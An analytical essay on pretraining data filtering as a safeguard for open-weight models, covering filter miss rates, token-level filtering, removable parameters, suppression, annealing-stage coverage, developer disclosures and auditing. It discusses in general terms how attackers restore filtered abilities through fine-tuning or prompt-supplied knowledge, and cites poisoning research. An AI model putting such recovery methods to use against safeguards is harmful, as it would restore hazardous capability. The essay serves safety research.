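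Their clearest demonstration of the speed effect comes from BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They first trained it to sort news stories by topic, then used an unlearning method to suppress its ability to tell two of the topics apart. With its original weights, the model recovered this ability after 280 updates. A version with rewritten weights but the same outputs needed only 25. They tried three learning rates for each version and reported the best result. The highest rate worked best for both, so an even higher one might have narrowed the difference. This was a single paired comparison, and the model had learned the ability before losing it, which makes the test closer to circuit breaking than to filtering.

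"Artifact" is therefore too strong a word for the Deep Ignorance result. Rewriting the weights leaves the models' answers unchanged, so the retest does not affect the finding that filtered models know less when released. It does not affect the WikiText result either. It does show that a slow recovery under one set of training conditions is weak evidence of a slow recovery under others. Elsewhere in their paper, Rosati and colleagues more carefully limit their conclusion to these runs and this training budget, and describe their theory as a limit on what developers can certify rather than on whether filtering is useful.

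O'Brien and colleagues had made a similar point. They tuned their attacks as well as they could, but warned that such tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker might achieve and that more effective attacks probably exist. The 10,000 steps in their main result are the length of one attack that the filtered models withstood, not the minimum effort needed to defeat them.

A better retest would repeat the fine-tuning on the labelled papers, search separately for each model's fastest settings, and score the results on the cloze subset. If the filtered model then caught up with the unfiltered baseline within a few hundred steps, the original claim would be seriously weakened. The Deep Ignorance team does not appear to have published a reply to Rosati and colleagues.

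### O'Brien's second thoughts

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering and training work, had become more critical of the paper by autumn 2026, for his own reasons. He still thinks filtering keeps a model from learning the removed material. But he worries that the paper was too favourable, and thinks it should have made clearer that filtering is not enough for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on the missing material or supply it in the prompt.

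He has also changed his view of the attacker. In 2025, he thought fine-tuning mattered less because models offered little obvious help to someone who already had the relevant documents or a search engine. He now thinks this was a mistake and that he focused too much on that summer's chatbots. He knows how to program, yet AI agents help him a great deal by running his experiments. Similarly, a capable model could help an attacker who has the documents but lacks the time or skill to use them.

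This weakens the argument from the cost of data. If a future model is valuable mainly because it can plan and carry out work, an attacker may gain a lot by giving it a modest collection of papers. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to help for a while but not to remain effective as models improve, and he wants open-weight developers to invest in stronger tamper resistance now.

The original experiments had already shown that filtered models were vulnerable to knowledge supplied in the prompt. They scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that supplied the relevant knowledge.

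## What happens when a filter misses some of the text

A filter with a given miss rate leaves more hazardous text in a corpus that had more to begin with. In Deep Ignorance, the extra-weak filter removed 0.94% of the documents in the pretraining corpus and 2.02% of those in the annealing mix, which gives a rough count of the hazardous documents in each. A filter that missed one in 100 of these would leave 94 per million documents in the pretraining corpus and 202 per million in the annealing mix. To leave only 94 per million in the annealing mix, it could miss only about one in 215.

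Several teams have trained small models to find out how much these misses matter, or to limit the harm they do. The teams tried to keep the models from learning Spanish, medicine or biology, and in one case virology and other sensitive subjects. They don't describe a separate annealing stage, so everything below about what their results mean for a late-stage data mix full of scientific papers is inference.

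### The first misses do the most damage

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained 64-million-parameter models on about 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, while trying to keep the models from learning Spanish. They filtered out Spanish stories but deliberately left some in, to imitate a classifier that misses part of its target. Leaving in even a small amount quickly made the model better at predicting Spanish. One per cent of the Spanish text was about 7 million tokens.

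Rathi and Radford (2026) found a similar result for medical text in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They filtered FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They made the classifier less accurate by randomly flipping some of its labels, then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Flipping one label in ten, for example, raises the error rate to about 19%. The first increases in error weakened the filter considerably, and later increases had less effect.

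A likely reason is that a model learns a subject's common words and patterns from the first examples it sees, and later examples mostly repeat them. If so, cutting misses from 2% to 1% helps more than cutting them from 40% to 39%, and a developer should hesitate to leave a small amount of hazardous text in the annealing mix just because the filter caught most of it.

Both experiments used random errors, but real classifiers tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. A classifier trained on few papers from some branch of virology may miss most papers from that branch, and a model could then learn the branch well even if the overall miss rate was low. Annealing mixes draw heavily on a few large sources, so a classifier that fails on one topic could let through many related papers.

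### What a stricter threshold costs

A developer can reduce misses by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this also removes more harmless text. Glarou and Jaggi measured this tradeoff for their own medical classifier. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. They chose a lower threshold that missed only 1%, but it removed a fifth of all tokens, and fewer than half of the documents it flagged in testing were medical.

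Rathi and Radford tried a range of thresholds and found that strict filters worked well given enough computation. A strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but only some of the rest, and a large model can learn most other subjects from what remains. But the strictest filters made models worse at everything, including subjects unrelated to medicine.

Anthropic trained classifiers to find whole documents with unwanted content, an experiment that Chen and colleagues described in August 2025 in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Rathi and Radford cite this work alongside *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that good document filters suppress capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Such filters can only keep or discard whole documents, so a low threshold discards useful science along with the hazardous text, and a high one lets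 more of the hazardous text through.

The trade-off is probably worse in an annealing mix, where a wrongly removed document is more likely to be a useful immunology abstract than a news story about the pandemic. The Deep Ignorance models whose annealing data was filtered with the blocklist alone had lower MMLU scores, which is weak evidence for this.

### Filtering single tokens

Much of the medical text in FineWeb-Edu is in documents about something else. By Rathi and Radford's count, 77% of the documents contain at least one medical token, but their document classifier flags only 18% as medical. Filtering out the flagged documents therefore leaves in most of the documents that contain medical tokens, though these may contain only a word or two. It also removes a lot of other text, because about half the tokens in the flagged documents are not medical. A model can learn from many short passages.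 GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French, apparently from French phrases quoted in its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads a medical token as context for the words that follow, but the training algorithm ignores its prediction of that token. This keeps sentences intact but lets the model learn something about medical words from their surroundings. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This prevents that learning but leaves gaps in the text.

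Both methods need a label for every token, and there were too many tokens for people to label. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and also marked neighbouring tokens that activated one medical feature more weakly. They then used these labels to train a classifier that needed much less compute, and ran it over the corpus.

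At 521 million parameters, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The gap was largest in the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. To compare them, Rathi and Radford estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss.

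The slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. The models' training data grew in proportion to their size, so training compute rose roughly with the square of the parameter count. This implies that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as an unfiltered one with 20 million.

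The difference in practical knowledge was smaller than one would expect from these numbers. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA, close to chance. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that prediction loss favours token filtering, because the method directly stops the model from training on medical tokens. The difference was clearer when the models had to write answers to consumers' health questions. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, rated the token-filtered models' answers far less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a smaller effect.

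Token removal was also harder to undo with fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed almost nine times as much medical text as the document-filtered model to match the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi tested token removal at 1.03 billion parameters and found a smaller advantage, about twofold. Their models were smaller and used a different training algorithm, so the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

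For an annealing mix, token filtering looks most useful on borderline papers. An otherwise harmless immunology abstract might contain one sentence that explains a hazardous mechanism, and a token filter could remove that sentence and keep the rest. It would help less with a paper that is entirely about a dangerous pathogen, because it would have to remove nearly everything. A developer could discard the clearly hazardous papers and use the token filter on those the document classifier was unsure about. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on biothreat text.

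### Whether larger models make misses more dangerous

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but Shilov and colleagues warn that larger models may need more accurate classifiers. Their warning draws on work by Souly and colleagues on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, a filter that misses a fixed share of hazardous documents becomes more dangerous as the dataset grows, because it lets more of them through.

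The two findings are compatible, because Rathi and Radford compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still have more of the hazardous knowledge than a smaller filtered model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues report both effects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which covers models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the filtered models grew, they fell further behind the unfiltered baseline on virology, but the larger ones still did better than the smaller ones.

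For misuse, the model's absolute level of capability matters more than how it compares with an unfiltered version, because an attacker cares whether the model can help. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. The models they tested are all smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter ones in Deep Ignorance, and much smaller than the largest open-weight models. It would be unwise to assume that scale will make up for a careless filter on the annealing mix.

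### Confining missed text to removable parameters

Another approach is to try to confine the effects of unwanted text that the filter misses to one part of the model. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and delete it after training. In their experiment with Spanish as the unwanted subject, this part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which combine information from different positions in the text, and 64 of the 2,048 units that process each position separately.

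The training procedure depends on how a document is labelled:

| Label | Parts of the model used for prediction | Parts updated |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | All | Only the removable part |
| Known to be harmless | All except the removable part | All except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Hazardous documents that a classifier misses end up in the unlabelled group. Training on them can change any of the model's parameters, but in practice it mostly changes the removable part. For example, once that part has learned Spanish from labelled text, it also responds strongly to unlabelled Spanish, so it receives most of the updates from that text. Researchers call this absorption.

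To measure how much escapes, Shilov and colleagues first trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve linking the amount of Spanish in the training data to the loss on Spanish. They then took a model whose removable part they had deleted and used the curve to look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match it. Their leakage rate is

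leakage rate = equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens.

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage rate of 0.0067. An ordinary filter has a leakage rate of 1 by definition, because the model learns from everything the filter misses.

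For the 64-million-parameter model, the rate stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. The upper end is equivalent to ordinary exposure to fewer than 6 million tokens. A plain filter that missed 1% of the Spanish would have let through about 7 million tokens.

Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but the range is narrow and Spanish is easy to separate from English. The unlabelled Spanish was also a random sample, so it closely resembled the labelled Spanish. A biology classifier may miss the papers least like those it catches, and the removable part of the model might not absorb them nearly as well.

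In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues used more realistic labels, from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. For the same performance on other subjects, their method removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, even when the filter also took out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

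The method did not clearly resist fine-tuning better than filtering did. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to return to the unfiltered baseline, the same as with the broad filter, compared with 85 million for the narrow filter. The whole corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so in each case the attacker had to supply well over half that amount.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several removable modules, one for each sensitive subject. They trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, and on smaller datasets covering virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, each supplying about 0.25% as much text as the general data. When they removed the labels from half of all the data, deleting a module removed more knowledge of its subject than filtering did. They measured knowledge only by prediction loss, and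 they list non-random label errors as an open problem.

This is the most promising method for text that a classifier can't place with confidence. A developer could treat the borderline papers in an annealing mix as unlabelled instead of choosing whether to keep or discard them. But the removable part would have to stay in place until annealing was over. If the developer deleted it at the end of pretraining, the only parameters that hazardous papers in the annealing mix could change would be those in the released model. Deleting it after annealing would matter especially for an open-weight release, since anyone who received the removable part could leave it switched on.

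### Training against the excluded text

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, periodically trains the model against some of the removed documents. The table shows how many millions of PubMed tokens of fine-tuning each model needed to match the unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
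| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression could help with documents the filter missed only if its effect spreads beyond the documents it uses, and Glarou and Jaggi found that it does. They suppressed web pages from FineWeb-Edu, but the models also became worse at predicting PubMed articles and answers to medical exam questions. In a test at 113 million parameters, suppression made fine-tuning harder even when the medical text stayed in the training corpus, though combining suppression with filtering worked much better.

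Classifier errors can do more harm in suppression than in ordinary filtering, because a harmless paper that ends up in the suppression set is lost as training material and the model also gets worse at predicting similar text. Glarou and Jaggi therefore chose the suppression set with a higher threshold than the filter's, taking only the highest-scoring 5% of the corpus. On test data, 94% of the documents above this threshold were medical. They did not test classifiers of different quality, so it is unclear how well suppression would work with a poor one.

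### When to start, and when it is safe to stop

Filtering works best when it starts at the beginning of training. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 521 million parameters and switched on loss masking at different points. Starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, even though all the text after that point was filtered. Filtering the annealing mix therefore cannot make up for an unfiltered web corpus.

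They did not test the opposite mistake, filtering the web corpus but not the annealing mix. But they suggest that a developer could train dual-use knowledge back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, and recommend doing so to give trusted users a more capable version. An unfiltered annealing mix might restore such knowledge by accident.

For suppression, by contrast, Glarou and Jaggi found that the latest start gave the most resistance to fine-tuning at every model size they compared. Their runs used the same number of suppression updates, starting at the beginning of pretraining or after 20% or 60% of it. With 521 million parameters, a model suppressed from 60% onwards needed 16 times as much fine-tuning text as one with filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for suppression from the beginning. However, the late start did more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, raising the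 loss on biology questions by 1.02 instead of 0.70.

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that early in training, a model has not yet separated medicine from other subjects, so suppressing medical knowledge then disrupts features used for those subjects too. Larger models may separate them sooner, which would explain why starting early became a relatively better option as model size increased. Late suppression may also last longer because less ordinary training follows it.

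If that is right, a developer who uses suppression should be wary of ending it before the annealing stage. Training on two million tokens of medical articles brought the largest suppressed model level with the unfiltered one. If about a billion tokens of the Deep Ignorance annealing mix were hazardous, as estimated earlier, a filter that missed 1% of them would let through 10 million. The comparison is loose, because the missed tokens would be scattered among 50 billion others, whereas an attacker can concentrate the text and choose the best learning rate. Continuing suppression through annealing might offset some of the effect, but its updates would shrink towards the end of the stage along with the ordinary learning rate.

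## Which training stages other open models were filtered at

O'Brien and colleagues reported separate removal figures for their pretraining corpus and their annealing mix. Four other open models are useful comparisons: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Beam from the start-up Reflection AI, and Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners.

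| Model | Date | Content removed | Stages named | Amount disclosed | Effect measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Pretraining | No removal rate given with the filter; several biology datasets cut by about half | Indirectly: no visible drop in biology compared with another OpenAI model |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026, weights in November | Cybersecurity text and vulnerability-research tasks | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | No figure in press accounts | Yes: 81.0% on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal |
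| Beam | November 2026 | No hazardous content named in the report's summary | None named in the summary | None given in the summary | The summary gives refusal rates, which do not test a filter |
| Evo 2 | February 2025 | Genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Pretraining and long-context mid-training | A whole category of viruses | Yes: poor predictions for the excluded viruses |

### What the developers removed, and when

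The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered the two models' data for harmful content "in pre-training". OpenAI reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. The training data contained trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

The card describes no stage between pretraining and post-training, which teaches a model to reason, use tools and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI may not have had a separate annealing stage, or it may count annealing as part of pretraining. If it counts annealing as pretraining, the filter may well have covered the annealing mix too, but the card's wording leaves this unclear.

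OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). This is much less selective than a filter because it reduces harmless and hazardous biology alike. If OpenAI dropped half the documents at random, a fact that appeared in ten of them would still appear in about five, and the chance of losing all ten would be about 0.1% (1 in 2¹⁰). Facts would often disappear only if they appeared in just one or two documents.

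Moonshot's filtering is more relevant to the annealing stage. The company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 24 October 2026. According to *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a report on the Belarusian technology site kv.by, Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at finding software vulnerabilities as post-training grew. Moonshot attributed this to cybersecurity material in the training data and to related reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both from the version it planned to release but kept general coding material.

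Press accounts differ on which training data Moonshot filtered for its new Kimi model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* mentions only a "training corpus", while The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* specifies mid-training corpora. The second description fits better with how Moonshot built the model, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls a post-trained version of Kimi K3. K3's pretraining was therefore already over, and filtering the original web corpus at that point would have meant training a new model from scratch.

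It is less clear why a post-trained model needed a mid-training corpus at all. One possible explanation is that Moonshot replaced some of K3's attention layers with a kind that uses less compute, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Such a change usually requires further training on ordinary text. However, kv.by describes the architecture as unchanged.

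Either way, K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. None of these accounts mentions a cybersecurity filter on K3's pretraining corpus. If there was none, Moonshot filtered only late in training, the opposite of filtering the web corpus but overlooking the annealing mix. The experiments with late-starting loss masking suggest that filtering only late works poorly.

Evo 2's developers had an easier filtering task. The model predicts the next DNA base, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant et al., 2025) describes pretraining on fairly short stretches of DNA, followed by mid-training on stretches of up to a million bases. Both stages drew on the same collection of genomes, so the team only had to exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as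 animals and plants) once. Genome databases also label viruses by type, so the team could remove the whole category without a classifier to judge the meaning of each document.

Beam has 501 billion parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens before a two-stage mid-training phase. The opening summary of Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites refusal rates as evidence of safety and mentions no filter for hazardous knowledge. The first mid-training stage includes a category called "STEM and Other Niche Knowledge", alongside programming and software tasks. This category would be an obvious place for a biology filter, because technical virology is most likely to appear in specialised scientific text.

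### What the tests compared

A clean test of a filter compares two models that differ only in the filtering. Moonshot came closest to this among the three language-model developers. According to The Indian Express, it compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that lacked the risk-reduction measures. Both models had to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and the version without the measures scored 90.5%.

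The older Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test, which kv.by identifies as xdev-bench-hard. Without the filtering, the move from K3 to K3.1 Pro would have added 57.2 points. With it, the new model still gained 47.7 points, or 83% as much:

(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 0.83.

The filtering therefore prevented about a sixth of the increase. The released model is still far better at this kind of hacking than its predecessor, which headlines about Moonshot "curbing" the model's abilities can obscure. The filtering looks more effective when measured by failure rate, because the filtered version failed 19.0% of the test, twice the unfiltered version's rate.

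Hacking may be harder to filter out than the biology in WMDP-Bio, where many questions test specific facts. The hacking test uses recently discovered flaws in the Linux kernel and in two programs that run JavaScript, so recalling old vulnerability reports would not be enough. A model has to read unfamiliar code, work out where it fails, and write and test an exploit. Much of that is ordinary programming and debugging, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

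Moonshot's comparison also combines two changes. The company removed text from mid-training and tasks from reinforcement learning, so the whole 9.5-point difference could have come from either one. Separating them would take four models:

| Mid-training text | Reinforcement-learning tasks | What the model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | The starting point for comparison |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | The effect of filtering the text alone |
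| Unfiltered | Filtered | The effect of removing the tasks alone |
| Filtered | Filtered | The combined effect |

The press accounts give results only for the first and last of these. Results for the middle two would greatly help a developer decide where to focus. If the model learned most of the skill from the reinforcement-learning tasks, a perfect filter on the mid-training text would hardly have changed the score.

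Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than removing hacking ability altogether. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another Chinese developer, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's internal test, and filtering kept K3.1 Pro from beating that score. A filter that only has to keep a model from surpassing an existing competitor can leave in a lot of hazardous ability, and the acceptable level rises whenever another company releases a stronger model.

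IT之家 also lists scores on a different hacking test, ExploitBench. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, behind three leading closed models: Claude Fable 5.1 (83.0), Claude Opus 5.5 (91.0) and GPT-6 Astra (100). These scores do not measure the filter's effect because the table has no score for the unfiltered version.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini is harder to interpret. o4-mini is a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not filtered its biology data in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better on biology. To keep refusals from distorting the result, they trained o4-mini to comply with harmful requests, using the same mixture of data as for gpt-oss. The two models then performed about equally well on biology, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had not produced "easy wins".

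This study and Deep Ignorance tested very different reductions in data, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. The strict filters in Deep Ignorance removed nearly all the documents they could identify as relevant. Wallace and colleagues attribute the contrast between gpt-oss and o4-mini to halved biology data, and half of a very large amount may still be enough for a model to learn from. The experiments with imperfect filters support this explanation, since the first documents missed weakened the effect of filtering the most.

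The comparison may also be very weak evidence about OpenAI's filter for hazardous content. Wallace and colleagues describe the difference between the two models in terms of the reduced datasets but don't specify whether o4-mini's data passed through the same filter. If it did, any effect of the filter would be present in both models and cancel out. The models could also differ in other ways that affect biology scores, such as size or the rest of their training text.

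Wallace and colleagues also draw the more reassuring conclusion that if halving the biology data made little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. This is reasonable for more text of the kind the model already had, but it does not follow for documents that the filter removed completely. The model may have seen nothing like them, so the first examples could teach it a lot.

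OpenAI researchers also attacked gpt-oss directly to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget that could run to millions of dollars. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's training tools. The training data included biology and chemistry questions from WMDP and exercises in finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. They also trained the model to search the web as it worked.

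After the attack, gpt-oss beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On another set of tests, which OpenAI ran with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model, with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI had judged o3 below its threshold for high biological risk, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

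This test is more useful than a plain knowledge quiz for deciding whether to release a model, because it estimates what an attacker could end up with. But it provides almost no evidence of how much the filter contributed, since Wallace and colleagues did not attack an unfiltered version of the same model. Web browsing makes the filter's effect even harder to isolate, because a model that can look up a missing fact depends less on having learned it. O'Brien later gave this as one reason for thinking that filtering alone is not enough.

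Evo 2's developers excluded data on viruses that infect eukaryotes from both training stages, and found in tests that the released model was poor at predicting these viruses' sequences. Black and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, that fine-tuning the model on the excluded kind of data restored some of its predictive ability.

Reflection AI reports that Beam refuses or steers away from harmful requests 88.9% of the time and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures measure how the model responds to requests, so they can't distinguish a model that lacks hazardous knowledge from one that has it and declines to share it.

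### When a developer does not mention a stage

A developer who has filtered a stage may have good reasons not to describe it. A list of removed sources could help an attacker decide what to put back. Companies also keep their annealing mixes secret for commercial reasons, since a good mix can improve test scores at little cost. The annealing stage of gpt-oss should therefore be listed as "not disclosed". It would be a guess to call it unfiltered, or to assume that a filter "in pre-training" covered everything before post-training.

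A summary of Beam that mentions refusals but no filter doesn't show that Reflection AI skipped filtering. Still, without evidence that Beam lacks hazardous knowledge, anyone who builds on it would be wise to plan as if the refusals were the main safeguard.

An omission means more in some types of document than in others. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that Moonshot's announcement was a launch post rather than a technical report, and that most of it lists benchmark gains. Few readers would expect such a post to break down removals by source. The same omission from a long technical report with a chapter on data would be stronger evidence that nobody ran a filter, though not proof.

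A vague claim can also make a developer's filtering look more thorough than it was. A company could truthfully say "We filtered our training data" if it screened its web corpus and then annealed on papers that nobody checked. A filter run once, early in the project, could miss datasets added to the annealing mix in the project's final weeks.

### How an outsider could check the annealing mix

The most basic requirement is an inventory of the annealing mix, with the number of documents and tokens from each source before and after filtering. It should also give the filter's version and threshold, and any sources the developer exempted. Totals for the whole training run are not enough. In Deep Ignorance, the annealing mix made up only about 9% of the training tokens, so leaving it unfiltered would have made little difference to the overall share of tokens removed.

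The inventory has to describe the final mix. After filtering, developers may add documents to replace those they removed, repeat some sources, or use a language model to rewrite papers as questions and answers. Each of these steps can bring hazardous text back in. A developer could run the filter again on the finished files and publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor could then confirm that the files under inspection are the ones the developer declared.

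The auditor would also need to read some of the documents that the filter kept. If a share *p* of them is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To bring that chance down to 5%, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. In the earlier illustration, a filter that missed one in 100 hazardous documents left about 202 per million in the annealing mix, so the auditor would have to read roughly 15,000 documents. Reading them would take a lot of expert time, and a clean sample still wouldn't rule out a slightly lower rate.

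Searching for technical terms can greatly reduce the number of documents an auditor has to read. Suppose 9% of the kept documents contain at least two terms from a blocklist, as in the refilled Deep Ignorance mix, and nearly all the hazardous documents are among them. The rate of hazardous documents in that group would be about 2,240 per million, so a sample of around 1,300 would be enough. The auditor should also read some documents from outside the group, in case the blocklist missed any hazardous ones.

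None of this shows that the model was trained on the declared files. The strongest check would be to repeat the annealing stage from the last pretraining checkpoint and compare the result with the released model. This would take about 9% of the original computation for a model like those in Deep Ignorance. Most outside groups could not do it for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but an auditor could repeat a short stretch of the training if the developer had saved enough checkpoints.

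Scores from before and after annealing would also help, even without access to the data. A sharp rise on a test of hazardous facts would suggest that the model learned them during annealing, or that annealing made it better at answering questions about facts it had learned earlier. A flat score is less informative if the web corpus was unfiltered, as it was for the Deep Ignorance baseline. The most convincing evidence would be a comparison with a second model annealed from the same checkpoint on the unfiltered mix.

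Someone who has only the released weights can do much less. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that K3.1 Pro is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so outside researchers can run hacking tests on it. To reproduce the 9.5-point difference, they would also need Moonshot's internal test and the version of the model without the risk-reduction measures. They could fine-tune the released model on unrelated text and see whether hidden abilities reappear, as happened in the circuit-broken Deep Ignorance model. That could show that the model still has an ability, but not which training stage the ability came from.

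Developers could let a trusted body, such as a government AI institute, audit the removed documents, the full blocklist and the training logs without publishing them. Removal counts for each training stage and broad type of source are much less sensitive, because they would give an attacker little help in finding hazardous material. Publishing those counts would let the public see whether the filter had covered the annealing mix at all.
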